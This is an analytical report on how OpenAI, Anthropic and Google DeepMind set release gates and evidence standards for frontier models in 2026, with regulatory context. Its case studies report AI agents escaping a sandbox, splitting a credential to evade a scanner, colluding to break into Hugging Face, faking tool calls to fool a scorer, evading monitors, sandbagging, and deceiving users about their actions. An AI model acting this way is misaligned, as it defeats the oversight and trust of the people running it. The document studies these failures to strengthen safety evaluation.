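The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service that must give permission before a model in a research job can produce output. Any job in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. This part of the system is fail-closed, so if the service breaks down or an attacker disables it, every request stays blocked until it recovers. The software can require an approved justification, but people still have to judge whether it is any good.

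### Anthropic's change from commitments to arguments

Anthropic's policy began with a much firmer rule. In September 2023, the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It defined these measures in AI Safety Levels, with stricter standards for more dangerous models.

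Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, instead consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with the company's own goals, and regular Risk Reports. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The newest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, which keeps the same main parts.

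The new policy dropped the pledge to hold back. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. Anthropic now commits to delaying only when it leads the field. If its competitors have strong safety measures, it plans at least to match them, but it will not delay its models if it makes a considerable effort and fails. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have made their requirements depend partly on what other developers do, although OpenAI presents this as an exception and still requires safeguards for High models.

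Mowshowitz's main complaint is that version 3.0 has no gate before deployment. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, can veto major advances in capability. But this is not a release gate, because nobody has stated beforehand which results would lead to a veto.

Anthropic now makes most of its safety argument in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the company's threat models, evidence and protections, and includes a review of past decisions. With each new model, Anthropic provides an assessment of what has changed since the last report. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to write this assessment after realising that one is necessary. Mowshowitz thinks reports on this schedule may arrive too late to affect a release, since new models appear about every two months.

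Anthropic concludes in the headings of its August 2026 report that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely" and that, if it exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The risk depends on both claims, because weak protection matters less if the danger is improbable. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that misalignment exists and the protections fail to contain it is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the same words mean 5% and 55%, the chance is 0.05 × 0.45, or 2.25%, nearly three times as high. Two readers could therefore accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

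Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the August report includes that review. Such a review may find mistakes in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's models have no hidden harmful goals.

Some of the roadmap's goals have a clearer test. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to develop a method for finding jailbreaks that at least matches the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. This kind of comparison gives a definite answer, but its value depends on the participants' skill, and Anthropic made the comparison itself.

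### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and research speed

Anthropic's system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as requiring the protections for known weapons in essentially all new models. On this reading, CB-1 no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and the important question is whether the safeguards work. Anthropic aims for a "strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

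CB-2 can still distinguish one model from another. Anthropic changed the wording of both CB-2 and the automated research threshold between the two most recent Risk Reports, so readers comparing verdicts over time have to check whether the models or the thresholds changed.

The research threshold contains a number. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic reaches it when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In November 2026 the company and its outside reviewers gave several answers to whether this had happened:

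- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
- On 9 November, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
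- On 10 November, Anthropic told the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed in current models.

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company. But they show that a release gate's outcome depends heavily on what the developer measures. A gate based only on the new model would have stayed open, while one based on the company's research would have closed a day later.

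The measurement is also imprecise. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. Whether this estimate meets a threshold of 2 depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | Threshold met? |
|---|---|
| Act when the best estimate reaches 2 | Yes, though only just |
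| Act unless the evidence rules out 2 | Yes, because the interval extends to 3 |
| Act only when the evidence establishes at least 2 | No, because the interval starts at 1.3 |

An early warning is meant to prompt a response before the danger is certain, so the most sensible rule is to act unless the evidence rules out a doubling. OpenAI also acts when it can't rule out that a model has reached a new level.

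It is also unclear whether AI must account for the whole doubling. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.5 and 2 times its earlier level. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

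Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up, which would increase the risk. METR had enough evidence to reach a conclusion, but the public has to rely on METR.

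Anthropic has since activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but thinks even a short one is enough to stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

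The 14-day waiting period is the kind of fixed rule that Anthropic had mostly abandoned. An auditor with access to the company's systems could check compliance by comparing two dates. But the rule doesn't require any evidence, and the period ends after 14 days even if no one has learned anything more about the model.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind sets out its rules in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version, which the company may have revised since, centers on critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. They cover areas such as cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

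Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold on its "early-warning" evaluations. The alert should come before a model reaches the critical level, because abilities can grow between tests. Suppose the coding agent's critical level is 10 successes in 100, and the company expects the success rate to double before the next test. An alert at 5 in 100 would be just early enough if the measurement were exact. But 5 successes in 100 trials have a 95% upper bound of about 10%, so the agent might already be at the critical level by then. The company would need either a lower alert threshold or more trials.

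When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the rule that corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council must review and approve the plan. For a model that reaches a critical level for misuse, staff write a safety case that takes into account how likely misuse is, how bad its consequences would be and how well the safeguards hold up. Google DeepMind may make the model generally available only after the responsible body finds the case adequate. The 2025 version of the lab's framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

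This is close to the process Buhl and colleagues describe, in which a reviewer examines a written case before a decision-maker acts on it. But under the framework, the company's own decision-making body determines what counts as "adequate".

The three developers' policies were more alike in 2025 than they are now. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three contained conditions for halting development and deployment if protections were insufficient. Anthropic has since made its condition depend on its lead over competitors.

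### Numbers, words and missing standards of evidence

The few numbers in these policies rarely decide whether a developer may release a model. The decision depends mostly on words.

| Developer | Numbers | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage; pre-determined test scores, whose values the framework omits | "Sufficiently minimize", "acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic | Doubled pace of AI progress; 14-day wait | "Strong argument" |
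| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds on early-warning tests | An "adequate" safety case |

OpenAI's figures for deaths and damage define how severe an event must be, but they don't limit its probability. Buhl and colleagues specified both severity and probability in their sketch. Without a limit on probability, nobody can work out how many trials a developer needs, or whether its tests could have detected a risk that is too high. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it could publish the probability it is willing to accept.

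The standard for the evidence itself is even vaguer. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the robustness of the test methods is one consideration in the same holistic judgement as the results. A gate should assess the two separately. A committee that weighs them together may decide that a score of 299 in 300 makes up for a record that contains only the words "no damage", which an evidence-sufficiency threshold would not allow.

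The framework also doesn't specify what the record of a test must contain, such as the exact model version, the scorer's identity or a list of planned runs. OpenAI's September recommendations come closer by including unchangeable transcripts and a limit on test recognition, but they apply only to training. Mowshowitz says that under its policy, Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Google DeepMind's councils could demand complete records as part of an adequate safety case, but the word "adequate" alone doesn't require them to.

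### Fixed rules against judgement

Mowshowitz argues for fixed rules. In his view, Anthropic's old safety levels existed to bind the company, so that it would have to either keep its promises when that became difficult or admit that it had broken them. An argument that only has to convince the company itself can't do this, because people who badly want to release a model will find a way to be convinced.

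The case for judgement is that a rule written in advance may test for the wrong thing. Developers don't know which abilities the next model will have, and a test that seemed demanding when they chose it may be useless a year later because every model passes. A rule that triggers needlessly also takes staff away from more serious risks. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argues that the new policy still serves the main purposes of the old one, including pressing the company to improve its protections and giving the industry a place to try out new practices. Mowshowitz disagrees. He accepts that nobody can know all the red lines, but he thinks it's a bad sign if a company can't state any.

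Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. The company withdrew its firmest rule after about 29 months, so a voluntary rule binds a developer only as long as the developer chooses to keep it. However, the withdrawal was public, and TIME reported it as the loss of the company's flagship safety pledge. A company that quietly lowered its standard for a "strong argument" would not attract such attention.

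Judgement has also led to more caution than any published rule required. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and delayed that training by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Critics will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic kept to that commitment unless it publishes what would satisfy it.

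The dispute over research speed shows the limits of a numerical threshold, because setting it at 2 left open what to measure and how certain to be. But the number also allowed METR to make a specific objection. METR wrote that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, and five days later Anthropic announced that the company had met it. METR's review may not have caused the announcement, but a reviewer would have struggled to object as clearly to a claim that an argument was "strong".

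Developers can fix some parts of a gate in advance and leave others open. They have good reason to leave the choice of tests open, because it depends on dangers they may not have discovered yet. But they can set the evidence-sufficiency threshold years in advance with little risk of choosing the wrong requirements. Whether the next model turns out to be dangerous in biology, hacking or something nobody has thought of, reviewers will need to know which version the testers examined, who or what scored it, and whether any runs are missing.

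## How release decisions of 2026 used their evidence

Four decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made public between July and September 2026 show how their standards work in practice. For each, this section covers what the developer claimed, what evidence it had, which criterion it used, what it decided, and what an outsider can't check.

| Model | Claim at issue | Stated criterion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
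| OpenAI's long-horizon model | New safeguards catch the serious failures seen in internal use | No published limit | Access paused, then partly restored |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards are strong enough for a model with Critical cyber ability | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Released from 3 September with its strongest cyber functions restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model is honest about its actions and stays within its authorised scope | No published limit | Release cancelled |
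| Claude Opus 5.5 | The model does not give dangerous help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Below the CB-2 threshold | Released on 22 September |

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

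In one case, OpenAI had the model attempt a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but under the contest's instructions, entries go on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published its result. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and they used it in later records.

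In another case, a scanner blocked the model's command because it contained an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that judges each action separately can miss such a plan, because each step may look acceptable.

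OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, gave users a better view of the model's actions, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. It then restored limited access.

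OpenAI's replays are weak evidence of a low failure rate. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the share of bad actions caught. If there were 20 replays and none contained a serious miss, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious misses would still be 14%. The replays also reused known failures, so they can't show how well the safeguards handle new ones. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so a replay without misbehaviour may not have tested the safeguards at all.

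The severity ratings are also open to dispute. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine it was using, and only a timeout prevented damage. Mowshowitz, commenting on OpenAI's later proposals for training, argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if something prevents it. OpenAI's rating may reflect the command's limited reach, but an outsider can't tell how much the timeout affected it.

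OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, but it doesn't report how many sessions this covers, so readers can't judge how low the rate of circumvention is. Resuming access was still reasonable for limited internal use, because OpenAI was monitoring the model and could pause it again, but the same evidence would be much too weak for a public release.

### The Hugging Face incident

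OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July, the day it found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the break-in began while the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

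The agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found that they could leave each other messages through a shared service that supplied software packages, and they exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. They then used credentials that other people had accidentally made public to get into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

Faulty test items helped cause this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An impossible task distorts the score and also gives a persistent model a reason to look for a way out.

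OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in, and the alert that led it to the cause came afterwards.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No halt reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
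| 5 July | After the package service failed, responders found that intruders had administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took it offline, closed the known holes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to the break-in the next day |

So the records existed, and people examined some of them in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Incident responders had seen the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp its significance in early July.

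The agents' reasoning was the most useful record, since they often stated their plans openly in it. But OpenAI had monitored such reasoning mainly in internal use and the largest training runs, not in every test with tools. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and no outsider has confirmed it.

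Staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so an alert alone would not have been enough. Under OpenAI's new response rule, which matters more, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as an immediate halt, but OpenAI's wording leaves the pause to people. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the alert.

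### What investigators could recover

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The researchers had a 20 July copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

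The researchers' first set of 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more transcripts from a simple search for use of the message board, some of which overlapped with the first set. The researchers then traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

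The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the researchers had to reconstruct the timing. Many transcripts were also missing small sections because the agents' software environments had restarted. More seriously, over 7% contained faked tool calls, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and were testing ways to fool it. The researchers found only small, obvious fakes, but they can't rule out more convincing ones.

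OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true, because a stored log that nobody altered can still contain a false description of what the agent did. A harness therefore needs a record of executed commands from a source the agent doesn't control.

There was so much material that the researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The researchers saw no sign that the agents reading the transcripts lied, but doubt that they would have noticed. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence, so it can't confirm OpenAI's claims about either.

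### The training pauses

After the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with possible internet access, then let each type of work resume once it met new controls. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the internal research model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

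OpenAI's conditions for restarting training concerned controls more than results. On 18 August, it wrote that it would use smaller training runs to gather more evidence of alignment before it began the large one. It started the large run on 28 August. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place but did not present the evidence from the smaller runs. Outsiders can see that the pause delayed training, but not whether the smaller runs went well or what result would have prolonged the delay.

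### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical began with an inference from incomplete evidence. After a few days of strong test results, the company announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it fully designated the model as Critical 25 days later.

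A model can reach the Critical level by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws had been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In further tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

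OpenAI was right not to rely on the perfect score, because the score wouldn't support the claim if the test was contaminated. The later results are stronger evidence, since a model can't have memorised a flaw nobody knew about. It's still unclear whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems, but if they don't, the error would only have meant stronger protection than Astra needed.

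The claim that Astra's safeguards were sufficient is harder to support. In tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's own refusals, if the attempts were independent. Astra also has other protections, including classifiers and monitoring of suspicious accounts, and the model's refusal rate doesn't measure how well the whole system works.

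OpenAI also built traps from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests and on whether Astra recognised the traps. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples when Astra reasoned at high effort. Apollo's samples did not come from OpenAI's traps, but the rate is high enough to make recognition a serious defeater.

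On the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added a comparison based on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

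These findings affect the comparison of flags. If both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases by GPT-5.6 Sol but only 40 by Astra, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. This explanation for fewer flags is less likely if the monitor relied mainly on actions, since Forkast reports that Astra is easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its actions alone. OpenAI also notes that the evasion results come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often in other tests. Still, two OpenAI safety results that look independent may share a weakness, and a reviewer would need the monitor's inputs for each flag to check whether they do.

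OpenAI treated uncertainty about Astra's abilities as a reason for caution, but not uncertainty about whether the monitoring worked. It could have held the release until it could rule out that the model evades its monitors. Instead, it disclosed that monitorability had declined and released Astra. It has set no public limit on how far monitorability may fall.

OpenAI at first opened advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. This restriction reduces the risk of misuse by customers but does less to address the risk of a model acting without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

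OpenAI changed its published evidence for GPT-6 Astra after release. According to the change log in the model's system card (2026), the company corrected its health results on 22 September because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. It also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. OpenAI deserves credit for these corrections, but anyone reviewing the 3 September release decision needs the results as they stood that day.

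### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two points. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

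The reasoning resembles the regression step in the coding agent's gate, which requires that a new version not be much worse than the current one. Deception about completed actions is a particularly good reason to stop, because it makes an agent's own account useless as evidence. If the coding agent claims to have left a settings file alone, the company must be able to trust that claim or check it another way.

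OpenAI has not published how much worse the model was, or whether it had set a limit before testing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a rule required the cancellation or executives looked at mixed results and decided against release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If so, the decision was partly a judgement about product quality, and OpenAI might treat a dangerous model that served its users well differently.

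Separately from the cancellation, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September after an agent got past internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. The cancellation did not retire the base model, which OpenAI hopes to train further for later releases, so a successor would need new evidence on both failures.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September after judging that it had reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for help with novel ones. That judgment depends heavily on where CB-2 is set, and Anthropic had moved that threshold earlier in the year.

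In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz compares CB-2, which had covered significant help to threat actors in general, with version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed the test to whether a model can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" of the kind that world-leading specialists have. He argues that the new test is strictly harder to meet and assumes that a shortage of top experts is the only obstacle that matters. A model that helped an ordinary team organise its work, find materials and avoid mistakes could be dangerous without replacing any expert. Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in the policy itself.

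The new test may still be better if a lack of expertise is what stops most groups. But "not CB-2" is a weaker assurance under the new wording than under the old.

A release decision can also rely on the safety assessment of another model. In its July system card for Opus 5, the version before Opus 5.5, Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. By September, after disclosing what its models did during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic was citing increased uncertainty. A reviewer of Opus 5.5 would therefore need to trace any such comparison back to the model that Anthropic tested directly and check whether the assessment of that model still holds.

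### Why the outcomes do not validate the gates

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's process can stop a planned release, but not whether OpenAI set the right threshold. Nobody will see how the model would have behaved with customers, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right to block it or whether it would have been harmless.

The absence of known harm after a release is also weak evidence that its safeguards work. Suppose Astra's safeguards were poor enough to allow one severe incident a year on average. If incidents occurred at random, the chance of none in the first month would still be 92%. With safeguards ten times better, it would be 99%, so a month without a severe incident is almost equally likely in both cases. Harm can also go unnoticed, as it did in July, when OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the break-in until a week after the break-in ended.

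The long-horizon model allows a better comparison because OpenAI could observe similar use under the old safeguards and the new ones. That comparison would count as evidence if OpenAI published the number of sessions before and after the change, the number of attempts to break a restriction, and how many of those attempts the monitor caught. OpenAI could publish these figures without releasing any transcripts.

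## Who sets the standard of proof and who checks it

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the criteria for their 2026 releases, ran most of the tests, judged the results and stood to earn money if the release went ahead. The company with the coding agent is in the same position. Its staff picked the limits and will decide whether the records are complete, and the company can sell write access only if the agent passes the release gate.

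### One company in every role

A conflict of interest can distort a decision even if everyone is honest, because testing involves many choices that could reasonably go either way. For example, the upper bound on the coding agent's success rate stays below the 10% limit only if its 60 refusals count as trials, and people who want the release will more easily think of reasons to count them.

A company that sets its own threshold also has a financial reason to make it too lenient, because it bears only part of the cost of a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that write access would earn the company $10 million, and that a serious failure would cost the company $20 million and its customers $80 million. If the probability of a failure is $p$, the company gains on average if $20p < 10$, or $p$ is below 50%. When the customers' losses are included, the release is worthwhile only if $100p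 < 10$, or $p$ is below 10%.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough". They point to food and medicines, where independent institutions determine how much risk is tolerable. Sanger (2026) makes the same comparison in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, noting that drug companies can't approve their own drugs. Drug companies do run their own trials, however, just as the operator of a nuclear plant writes its own safety case. The regulator's main job is to judge whether the evidence is enough. AI developers could likewise keep testing their own models while somebody else judges the evidence.

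### What each reviewer can see

How much an outside reviewer can correct depends on their access. Four kinds of reviewer could check different things about the coding agent's result of 299 blocked writes in 300.

| Access | What the reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Whether 299 meets the published limit | Whether the 299 results were genuine |
| The agent and its safeguards | Whether new attacks get through | How the company arrived at its own figure |
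| Full traces | Whether each recorded run supports its mark | Runs the company left out, and anything the harness didn't save |
| A place inside the company | Which tests staff planned, dropped or repeated, and what they knew when they decided | Whatever the company keeps from the reviewer |

Reviewers need both model access and full traces because each provides information the other doesn't. A reviewer with access only to the agent might discover that it hides changes inside scripts, but couldn't tell whether the company had left failed runs out of its count. MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* quotes Bill Wright of Everpure, who says auditors need the underlying data and records, including how models changed over time and what they did after deployment. Everpure sells data storage, so it would profit from a rule requiring those records. But the investigation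 of the Hugging Face break-in supports his point, since OpenAI supplied many of the transcripts only after the researchers questioned whether its first set was complete.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could have seen OpenAI's agents using their message board in May, weeks before the break-in, and asked why the tests were still running.

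Sanger compares embedded experts with International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who work for the agency and not for the nuclear sites they visit. An AI evaluator whose access depends on the developer's goodwill is in a weaker position and may hesitate to publish a finding that could end that access. Even a frank evaluator may be unable to show the public why a conclusion is right, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. The evaluator therefore needs a fixed term, a right to publish, and pay that doesn't depend on the verdict.

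### What the law requires of evidence

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that by default includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine its developer. But the Act doesn't define how much evidence is enough. It doesn't specify a number of trials, a confidence level or what a test record must contain.

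Developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter requires them to define acceptable risk, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Their evaluations must be valid and reproducible. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report that includes random samples of the model's test inputs and outputs.

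These requirements come closer than the Act to setting a threshold for sufficient evidence. Officials can use the samples to compare some results with the underlying traces, but a few samples can't establish that every run was included. The developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release.

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an outside evaluation before release or set a threshold for how much evidence is enough.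 If a developer's framework promises a "strong argument", the state can enforce that promise under SB 53, but the law doesn't define "strong".

Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but requiring an audit doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. An annual audit also isn't a release gate. If new models keep appearing about every two months, each audit will cover about six that have already been released.

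Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Australian government announced a planned law requiring companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. A regulator would enforce the law with significant penalties. The government has not yet specified which models the law will cover or when it will start.

Many developers have also accepted some outside testing in the Paris call for AI safety and security. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the call.

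### The American review and its secret criteria

The United States has a pre-release review for frontier models, but the public doesn't know its criteria. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the review is about cyberattacks, passing it is no evidence that a model is safe in biology or stays within its instructions.

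Under the executive order, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a rejected draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the review as a partnership that protects security without burdening innovators.

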